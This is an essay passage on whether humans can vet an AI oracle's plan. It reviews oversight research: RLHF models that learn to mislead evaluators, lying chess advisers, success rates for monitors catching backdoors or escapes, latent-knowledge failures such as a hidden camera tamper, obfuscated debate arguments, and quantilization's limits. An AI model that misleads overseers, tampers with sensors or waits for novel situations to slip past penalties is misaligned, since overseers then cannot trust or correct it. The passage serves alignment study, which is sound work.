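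The training made evaluators approve outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but hardly made the outputs more correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

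This result is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models than people once took it to be. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to determine the right answer. The model that assigned the rewards wasn't given the story. When they repaired one version of the story task and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, and they still think the general risk is plausible.

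Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that they had hidden the story to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

The critics' version seems a more realistic description of how companies train chatbots. But the faulty setup is uncomfortably close to the operators' situation, because they would be judging a plan without most of the facts that determine whether it is safe, just as the reward model scored answers without access to the story. If an oracle were trained on such judgements, it would have learned to sound right even when nobody could correct it.

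*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence. RLHF raised the share of responses that the evaluator rated perfect to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the remaining errors to be especially hard to find: training removes the ones that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers aren't used to looking for.

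Operators who keep rejecting plans until one satisfies them are selecting for plans that win their approval, even though nobody trains Bengio's predictor to please reviewers.

### Weak chess players with lying advisers

Chess is one way to study how people cope with advice from someone more capable. *Deception Chess*, by the forum user Zane, describes a game in which a weak player faced an opponent likely to beat him. Three stronger players advised the weak player, but two of them were secretly trying to make him lose.

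The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800–900, the computer he faced was perhaps 1,200–1,300, and his advisers were around 1,500–1,600. Alex won. He said that judging the suggested moves was much easier than finding moves himself, and that he could recognise good ones he wouldn't otherwise have considered. This is what Christiano would expect. But Alex didn't work out who was lying, and at the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

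That liar, aphyer, planned to gain Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended too soon. Aphyer once invented a threat to Alex's queen to scare him away from what looked like the best move. The threat turned out to be real, so the lie probably saved Alex from a serious blunder that the honest adviser had supported. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple, winning position, and Alex refused because it looked like a trick. Suspicion can protect operators from bad advice, but it can also make them reject a good plan that looks strange.

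In the second game the gap was wider. Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1,900. He couldn't follow more than a move or two of their reasoning, so they argued about general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to show why his suggestions were better. With time running out, Max captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. He lost his queen on the next move and then the game. Afterwards he correctly identified both liars.

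Alex won without knowing whom to trust, and Max lost even though his suspicions were correct. These games are weak evidence, because Zane organised only two, Max was also confused about how to write down moves, and the liars weren't very good at lying. Operators should still worry about Max's difficulty. Once they can't follow the reasons for a step, they have to fall back on general principles, which the oracle can cite for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

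### When the checker is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of such gaps with AI models on both sides. In each of four games, one model tried to get away with something and another tried to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a checker with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

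1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A checker 400 points behind its opponent in a game would win about 9% of the time. But a model that is 400 points stronger in general may have a larger or smaller lead in any one game, so the researchers fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. They then calculated how well people would do with a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every check does, and the researchers chose the number of checks that gave the best chance of success.

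For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | What the checker has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |

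Debate's far higher success rate doesn't show that it works better than the other games, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while players who act at random in the other games almost never win. At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is 1.7 percentage points above chance, and with larger gaps it moves even closer to 50%.

Some of the results are more encouraging. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. This suggests that good checkers may hold up against cleverer opponents on some tasks. But the success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines, and the models in the experiments acted deceptively only because a prompt told them to. An oracle that could plan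 how to stop every rival project would probably be much more than 400 points ahead of its operators, and nobody knows whether the lines continue that far.

Using other AI systems as reviewers doesn't remove the difficulty. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of experimental designs that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sounder design, and the order of the two designs affected their choices. The paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals can have several flaws at once and, like the oracle's plan, come with no clean version for comparison.

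### How much a favourable review is worth

Suppose that the reviewers are nevertheless good at their job. They pass 90% of safe plans and only 5% of dangerous ones (both figures are invented). If a share s of all working plans is safe, the chance that a plan they pass is safe is

0.9s ÷ (0.9s + 0.05(1 − s)).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 working plans are safe, and reviewers pass 90% of the safe plans and 5% of the dangerous ones. They pass 90 safe plans and 495 dangerous ones, so a passed plan is safe only about 15% of the time. If 90% of the plans are safe, the same reviewers pass 8,100 safe plans and 50 dangerous ones, so a passed plan is safe about 99% of the time.

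The table adds two more starting shares and shows what happens if the plan also passes a second group of equally good reviewers whose mistakes are independent of the first group's.

| Share of working plans that are safe | Chance of safety after one review | After two independent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.97% |

Two people could therefore agree about how good the reviewers are and still disagree about whether to follow a plan that passed, because they start with different estimates of the share of effective plans that are safe, which the review doesn't measure. Someone who thinks nearly all effective plans are hostile should expect a passed plan to be dangerous, while someone who thinks most are harmless can reasonably trust it.

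In principle, the operators could estimate the share of safe plans from how many pass review. With these reviewers, about 6% of plans would pass if 1% were safe, and about 82% if 90% were. A high pass rate would be reassuring if the reviewers really do stop 95% of dangerous plans. But the operators can't measure that rate for plans of this kind, because the only sure way to learn which ones are dangerous is to follow them. If the reviewers were easier to fool than everyone thought, many plans would pass even if few were safe.

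The second column of results also depends on the two reviews being independent, which is hard to achieve. Two groups of experts who went to the same universities, or two AI models trained on the same text, tend to miss the same things. If they miss exactly the same dangerous plans, the second review adds almost nothing. Bowkis and colleagues think such overlap could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is correct.

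Repeated attempts make the review even less reliable. Suppose the operators send each rejected plan back for rewording, which changes its appearance but not its substance, and each version of a dangerous plan has an independent 5% chance of passing. Over 60 attempts, a dangerous plan has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of passing at least once. A safe plan is almost certain to pass too, so the review barely distinguishes between them. If 1% of plans were safe at the start, a plan that eventually passes still has only about a 1% chance of being safe.

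Operators who believe that 1% of plans are safe before review may want to be 99% sure that a plan that passes is safe. Reviewers who pass 90% of safe plans could then pass no more than about one in 10,900 dangerous plans. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs they saw, even before any training had made those outputs more convincing, though they had only a few minutes for each decision.

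## Asking the oracle to explain the plan

Operators who can't work out a plan's effects could ask the oracle what each step does and why it is there, and follow the plan only if they understood every important step. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner. An oracle that gave the design to people in the thirteenth century could also teach them that a gas cools as it expands, and they would then know why cold air comes out.

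The rule depends on the quality of the explanations. An oracle might give reasons that have little to do with how it arrived at the plan, or accurate reasons that nobody can follow. A long explanation also brings back some of the danger of reading the oracle's output.

### A summary that people can question

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to explain its answers in a summary, and to let a person or another AI ask for a more detailed justification of any argument in the summary. They compare this to scientists reviewing each other's results.

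The 2026 paper on the predictor describes how this would work. The predictor can answer a question immediately, which Bengio likens to human intuition, or it can take longer and reason. When it reasons, a second model called the explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that might bear on the question. Many concern causes that nobody has observed directly. The predictor, not the explainer, gives each statement a probability of being true, and then estimates how likely the answer would be if the statement were true and if it were false. The system averages over these cases and returns the result with the statements it used.

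Suppose a plan claims that publishing a rival laboratory's safety records will make the laboratory close. The operators ask why, and the explainer proposes the statement "its largest investor will withdraw". With invented numbers, the predictor gives this a 70% chance, and gives the laboratory a 90% chance of closing if the investor withdraws and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance that it closes is then

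0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The operators can go on to ask why the investor would withdraw, and get another set of statements with their own probabilities.

This calculation uses the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where X is the answer and z runs over the possible cases. If the predictor's immediate answer had been 90%, it would have contradicted its own reasoning. A predictor that breaks this law gives answers that depend on how somebody breaks up the question, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out. Bengio's training would penalise such contradictions.

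An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. People often invent reasons afterwards, and language models can do the same. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a current model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, can be nonsense that people believe and that passes the tests they use in training. Researchers can test faithfulness by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. The visible reasoning of leading models is also becoming less informative about how they reach their answers.

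Scientist AI calculates its answer from numbers attached to its stated reasons. If the operators learn that the investor has signed a contract to stay, they can add this to the question, and the chance of closure should drop to about 10%. Disproving a reason that was invented after the answer wouldn't have that effect. But the 70%, 90% and 10% all come from a neural network that nobody can read. The operators can ask for the reasons behind those numbers too, but wherever they stop, some numbers will have no stated reasons.

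### Getting beliefs instead of imitation

Marking most training text as something that somebody said keeps the predictor from taking it as fact, but doesn't by itself teach the predictor which claims are true. On subjects such as history or psychology, there is little to learn from except what people have said. Bengio's paper therefore also requires the explainer to include the truth of any claim a document makes among the possible causes of that document.

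Suppose a company's report states that a chemical is harmless. The training data record only that the company wrote this, along with the date and source. The explainer must propose "the chemical is harmless" as one possible cause of the report, perhaps alongside "the company is afraid of a lawsuit". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities until they help account for the report, hospital records and everything else in the data. No label in the data says whether the chemical is harmless, so the predictor's probability comes from how well the statement helps explain what people wrote and measured.

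The oracle is trained to estimate the posterior, which is the probability each competing explanation deserves given the evidence. If "the chemical is harmless" is written in the form reserved for facts, the oracle estimates the probability that the chemical is harmless, whereas in the other form it estimates only how likely somebody is to say so.

This works only if a sentence in the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning. Bengio argues that it will, because one fact can explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and arguments from many sources. A sentence that had a hidden meaning would fit this evidence less well and need a longer description. He treats this as an assumption that researchers have to test, for instance by rewording or translating a statement and checking whether its probability changes. His mathematical guarantees also require training the predictor from scratch. He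 told 80,000 Hours that retraining an existing model this way might still make it more honest, but without the guarantees.

A plan better than any human strategist's will probably depend on ideas that few people have written about, and the data do least to determine what sentences about such ideas mean. Bengio's paper says that the predictor should be uncertain or decline to answer in such cases. That would be safe, but it would leave the operators with an unexplained step in the plan.

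An honest predictor could also be wrong about causes. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that nobody can learn what causes what from data alone. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Finding out which requires making assumptions or intervening in the world. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The post's author answered that such a system could only collect causal ideas that humans had already written down.

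That objection seems too strong, because the training data would include the results of many experiments. But it matters for a plan whose main step nobody has tried. The oracle would have to explain that step by extrapolating from what people learned in other cases, and its explanation could be honest but wrong.

### The diamond and the cameras

A harder problem is that an AI may work out something important and never report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align powerful AI.

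The vault is full of machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. The AI then searches for a series of actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some series include swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the cameras, but the predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve.

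The AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Otherwise it couldn't have predicted the camera's images after they stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and the problem is how to get the AI to report it.

A plan for stopping rival AI projects could fail in the same way. The operators would judge its success by inspectors' reports, satellite images and records of electricity use. If they searched for the plan with the best predicted reports, they might get one in which the inspectors walk through empty halls while the chips run somewhere else. They could ask for more inspectors, as the owner of the diamond could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the sensors.

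The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions about what is really happening. People would train an extra component, the reporter, on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the right answers, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they can't understand. Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A direct translator converts the AI's own picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage.

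| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | A diamond | It is gone | It is there |

If the training scenes are all like those in the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, so we can't tell from their scores which one training has produced. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

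ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training prefer the direct translator and found each insufficient, but they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. In a later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC returns to the vault example and looks for a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will actually stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

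*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proved that the ambiguity is general. One of its examples is a model that learns to judge whether programs are correct from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, which differs from the truth only for programs that would fool the engineer. The theorem covers any training that depends only on a system's behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another. Such training may produce a system that reports the evaluator's conclusions instead of its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will be dishonest in this way.

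The theorem shows only that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, not how often dishonesty would result. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal calculations.

### What Scientist AI may leave unsaid

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Bengio may be able to avoid the problem, because his training favours systems that use short explanations of the data, and he expects these to involve facts about the world more than facts about what people would conclude. Scientist AI also differs from ARC's imagined AI, whose variables have no names, so nobody knows where to look for the one about the diamond. Scientist AI's variables are English sentences, so a user can ask about "the diamond is in the vault".

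Bengio told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that the method "doesn't completely solve the ELK challenge" (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). The guarantees cover only statements in natural language, and the network might contain other beliefs that aren't in language. Bengio still expects that people who ask a question in words will get an honest answer.

Bengio concedes the same point in his paper and describes the remaining worst case, in which a hidden process inside the network could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. He argues that this process would either have to show up in the explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training penalises.

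An explanation could also mislead operators without any intent to deceive. The predictor's estimate that a step will work may rest mainly on a pattern that nobody has words for. The explanation could then be entirely true but omit the main reason for the estimate, and further questions wouldn't reveal it because the operators wouldn't know what to ask.

### Two AIs arguing about one claim

Even if every answer is honest, operators who follow up every claim will run out of time. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim rests on three others and the operators follow them down five levels. One step of a plan then leads to 3⁵, or 243, claims at the lowest level, and a 40-step plan leads to 9,720. The operators therefore have to choose which claims to check without knowing where the mistakes are.

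In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who is right. The attacking AI therefore has a reason to point out flaws in the oracle's plan. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the defender goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The attacker then picks one line that relies on a software library and argues that the library doesn't behave as the defender thinks. The defender cites the library's manual, and the attacker replies that the company has a different version installed. To settle the dispute, the judge only has to check which version is installed.

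Debate between the two AIs fails if the defender's argument is too tangled to refute. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many subclaims that are all hard to check. Both AIs may know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can find it. Similarly, an auditor may be certain that a company has no money but be unable to find the false entry among a million transactions. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it arose naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020, so a debater may produce such arguments without being told to. One earlier solution was to make the debaters write out the full argument, but then the debate no longer narrows to one small claim.

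The 2025 proposal gives the debaters different jobs. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If an argument contains a flaw that nobody can find, the estimator wins by giving the subclaims low probabilities, because the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

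Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability.

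Debate would be very useful for the parts of a plan that depend on facts a judge can look up, such as a software version. The judge can't look up how a foreign government will react next spring, however far the two AIs narrow down their disagreement. Debate can also release dangerous knowledge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who are honest and keep to the task may still disclose undesirable information in the transcript.

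### Forty explanations that all have to be right

Stability is a problem for long plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has 40 steps, that the oracle's explanation of each step is right 99% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 explanations are right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About one plan in three would therefore contain at least one step that doesn't do what the operators think it does. If each explanation were 98% reliable instead of 99%, the chance that the whole plan is sound would fall to about 45%. To raise that chance to 99%, no more than about one explanation in 4,000 could be wrong.

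Many of these errors would be harmless, and the operators might notice one early enough to stop. They could also ask for a plan with spare steps, so that it still works if a few steps fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar for software, where many overlapping tests can support a conclusion even if no single test is decisive. But spare steps don't prevent harmful side effects from steps that work, such as a poisoned river.

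The errors may not be independent, since one oracle wrote all 40 explanations. If a single mistaken belief causes all the errors, and each explanation is still right 99% of the time, then 99% of plans are wholly sound and 1% are wrong at every step. If the errors instead never occurred together, only 60% of plans would be sound. The chance that a plan is wholly sound can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related.

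Errors in the explanations are much harder to notice when they share a cause. If errors are independent, a wrong explanation of step 12 will often contradict correct explanations of steps 11 and 13. If all the explanations come from the same mistake, they will agree with each other, and the operators will probably take this as a sign that the plan is sound.

A human simulator would produce errors of this kind. It gives correct explanations whenever people would reach the right conclusion by themselves, so it could build an excellent record on ordinary plans. When a plan would fool people, the simulator would explain every deceptive step the way they already found convincing. Suppose that one plan in a hundred has such a flaw, and that the flaw makes a plan look better than all the sound ones. The chance that a search through 300 plans includes a flawed one, and therefore picks it, is 1 −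 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The record of 99% would be accurate for plans in general but would be very weak evidence about the plan the search picked.

A second AI that learned from the same people's judgements could be a human simulator too, so its agreement would add little.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even if the explanations are honest and correct, the operators still have to understand them. Chess offers some evidence about whether people can learn what a superhuman machine has discovered. The program AlphaZero became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to humans and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

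The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with those it considered and rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern, which they call a concept, only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

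Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions and gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) at first and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because only four players took part. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the players may simply have started to look for stranger moves.

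In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's new position weakens the enemy king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

The study supports the idea that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but the grandmasters learned from examples alone, without verbal explanations. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly because generated explanations can fail, and they warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them. These concepts may be close to the kind of belief that Bengio's guarantees don't cover, since AlphaZero used them successfully but nobody could put them precisely into words.

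Operators would also have a harder task than the grandmasters, because they need to recognise when the oracle is wrong. The study counted a puzzle as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well people learned to agree with AlphaZero. Operators can't practise on dozens of examples either, because nobody has a collection of successful plans for stopping every rival AI project.

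### Whether full understanding is too much to ask

If operators follow only plans that they fully understand, they give up every plan that depends on an idea they can't learn. This might exclude many plans, just as the filter removed 97.6% of AlphaZero's candidate concepts. Yudkowsky would expect it to exclude every plan strong enough to work, since he thinks a pivotal act has to use something that people haven't worked out.

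But a plan that is very hard to find may still be easy to explain to people who didn't find it themselves. If some plans of this kind would stop the rivals, the operators lose very little by following the rule, which also protects them from many of the plans that would fool them. Nobody knows whether such plans exist, but Christiano's view that checking is much easier than inventing suggests that they may, at least for the smaller contributions he has in mind.

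Operators need to understand a good deal about why a plan for stopping every rival works before they can predict what it will do. Regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding why they work, but they can rely on trial results. The plan has no trials behind it, so operators have to predict its effects from the oracle's explanation.

Understanding a step isn't enough to ensure it is safe to follow if the step starts another reasoner, which Soares warned a plan might do. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of a cure for cancer whose steps include building an AI agent. The oracle's explanation of this step could be short, honest and perfectly clear, but the operators still wouldn't know what the agent would do next year, so they would have to refuse the step.

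Learning also takes time. The grandmasters had studied chess for most of their lives before they saw AlphaZero's puzzles, but the operators might have to learn a new science within the time Yudkowsky allows them, which is two years at most. The less time they have, the more their plan must rely on ideas they already know.

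## Asking for a conservative plan

Operators who can't check or fully understand a powerful plan could ask for a conservative one that keeps to familiar steps. Researchers have proposed several ways to get such a plan from an AI. All of them make the plan somewhat less powerful, so the operators need to know whether it could still stop their rivals.

### Short plans and narrow subjects

One way to get a conservative plan is to have the oracle give only the broad outlines, as Ngo suggested. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could keep the helpful part of a plan while removing the harmful part, but a length limit rules out some kinds of harm. A single page can't hold the full design of a nanomachine that nobody understands. People have to work out the details themselves, and they will mostly use methods they know. But the main idea can be harmful too, as a one-line suggestion to cool refrigerators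 with chlorofluorocarbons would have been.

A short plan is also useless if the details are the hard part, as they are for nanomachines. It could help more with monitoring of the kind Ngo proposed in the 2021 conversation, where people would watch AI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. A page might be enough if all that is missing is a clever way to inspect data centres.

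Yudkowsky preferred to limit what the AI thinks about. He expected the first usable alignment method to be about 98% keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it doesn't need, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous topic without inventing a strategy that kills everyone. For example, an AI might be superhuman at designing nanosystems but poor at understanding and manipulating people. Asked whether anyone could build such a system, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and said he didn't know how. Even if someone did build it, it could help only with a technical way of stopping rivals, because a plan that depends on governments requires understanding people.

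The operators could instead list forbidden steps, but they would have to think of every step worth forbidding. Yudkowsky argued that a rulebook that reliably produced good results would need an unmanageable number of rules, because reality is complicated. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), found a way to replace the list with human behaviour as the standard for what is normal.

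### Choosing at random among good human plans

Taylor's method, quantilization, starts with the plans that people might propose. An AI ranks them by how well it expects them to work, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose 1,000 people each write a plan, and one of these plans would cause a catastrophe. An AI that always takes the highest-ranked plan will choose the catastrophic one if it ranks first. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks one of the ten highest-ranked plans at random, so its chance of choosing the catastrophic one is at most 10%.

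In general, if people would propose a plan π with probability D(π), a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

D(π) ÷ q.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the human proposals, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the average harm of those proposals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, puts this limit at ten times the human average for a 10% quantilizer and a hundred times for a 1% quantilizer. No other strategy that keeps expected harm within the same limit does better.

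The operators get this guarantee without having to recognise a harmful plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random choice is almost certainly safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Someone who searches very hard for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test may end up with the rotten one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one human plan in a million would cause a catastrophe. With q at one in a thousand, the risk is at most

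0.000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. But if only one human plan in a billion would stop every rival, the operators have to set q near one in a billion to be likely to get such a plan. The bound is then 0.000001 ÷ 0.000000001 = 1,000. Since no probability can be greater than 1, the operators have no guarantee at all.

The table shows what happens in between if the rate of catastrophic plans stays at one in a million and the AI ranks every plan that would work above every plan that wouldn't.

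| Share of human plans that would stop every rival | Largest q that always gives a working plan | Upper limit on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million or fewer | 1 in a million or less | None |

If a share s of human plans would work and a share h would be catastrophic, the limit is h ÷ s. So unless people propose working plans more often than catastrophic ones, quantilization can't guarantee anything about a plan that works.

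The operators could accept a larger q and a lower chance of success, but the ratio of the limit on the risk to the chance of success stays the same. In the third row, raising q to 1 in 1,000 reduces the limit on the risk from 10% to 0.1% and the chance of getting a working plan from 100% to 1%.

The true risk may be far below the limit. If catastrophic plans were no more likely than others to rank highly, the risk would stay at one in a million however small q was. The risk reaches the limit only if all the catastrophic plans are in the top fraction. Many of them may be in that fraction for a goal like stopping every rival, because ruthlessness probably helps.

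Yudkowsky knows of no sufficient act within human reach, so he would expect s to be practically zero, which would make the method useless for a pivotal act. The method looks much better for the smaller contributions that Christiano has in mind. For example, if one human proposal in a hundred would improve the inspection of data centres, the operators could get such a proposal with a risk of at most 0.01%.

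### What the bound assumes

The guarantee depends on how good the human plans are. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes it a condition that people's demonstrations reflect any requirement missing from the instructions. *When to use quantilization* illustrates this with a teacher who may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

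This is reasonable when people demonstrate how to drive a car, but doubtful when somebody asks them how to stop every AI project on Earth, because that question tends to prompt drastic answers, such as bombing data centres. Nobody knows what share of their proposals would end in catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the share is below one in a million, people would have to carry out about three million proposals without a catastrophe.

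The human plans may also include handing the problem to a powerful AI. MIRI says a quantilizer can avoid creating a maximising AI if doing so would be bizarre among the plans humans propose. That may have seemed a safe assumption in 2015, but today many people would suggest using a stronger AI against rival projects, so a quantilizer could easily choose a plan that starts such an AI.

If the operators drop the human standard and draw from the best of all possible plans, they lose most of the benefit. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that most goals give a perfect optimiser reason to seek power, and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including quantilization.

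Whether quantilization is the best choice also depends on what the ranking leaves out. Carey shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the ranking can greatly overrate a plan but can't underrate it by more than a fixed amount. If the ranking can greatly underrate a plan but not greatly overrate it, either copying people or taking the top plan gives a better guarantee.

Finally, the bound covers only one choice. Suppose the operators quantilize three stages of a plan separately, with q at one in a thousand, and disaster follows only from a particular combination of the three choices. That combination can become up to a billion (1,000³) times as likely as it was among human plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes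 a kind of independence between costs that probably fails when a plan's steps are harmful only in combination.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, each with a misleading reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. An agent trained only on the reward leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained only on the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of people only on the robot task. On the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gives a guarantee.

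### Staying close to a predicted human

A quantilizer with q at one in a billion needs about a billion human plans to find one that qualifies. Nobody can collect that many, so the operators would have to train a model to predict what people would propose. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on a newsletter by the research group Forethought.

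AI companies already rely on predicted humans in a similar way. When they train a text-predicting model to earn reward, they penalise it for drifting too far from the original. They usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which is the average amount of evidence an observer would get that the new model, rather than the original, is choosing the actions. The penalty is meant to keep the system from doing anything a person wouldn't do.

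Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail for a very capable system. A careful predictor has to stay uncertain about what people would do in situations that nobody has faced. Suppose nobody in the training data has released an untested nanomachine or lived through the day after a rival announces a superintelligence. One hypothesis that fits all the data is that people act normally until such a situation arises and then do whatever scores highest. If this hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that people keep acting normally, the predictor has to give it at least about a millionth as much weight, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A system that searches for high scores can therefore wait for the new situation, switch to the highest-scoring behaviour, and still count as only slightly different from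 a human.

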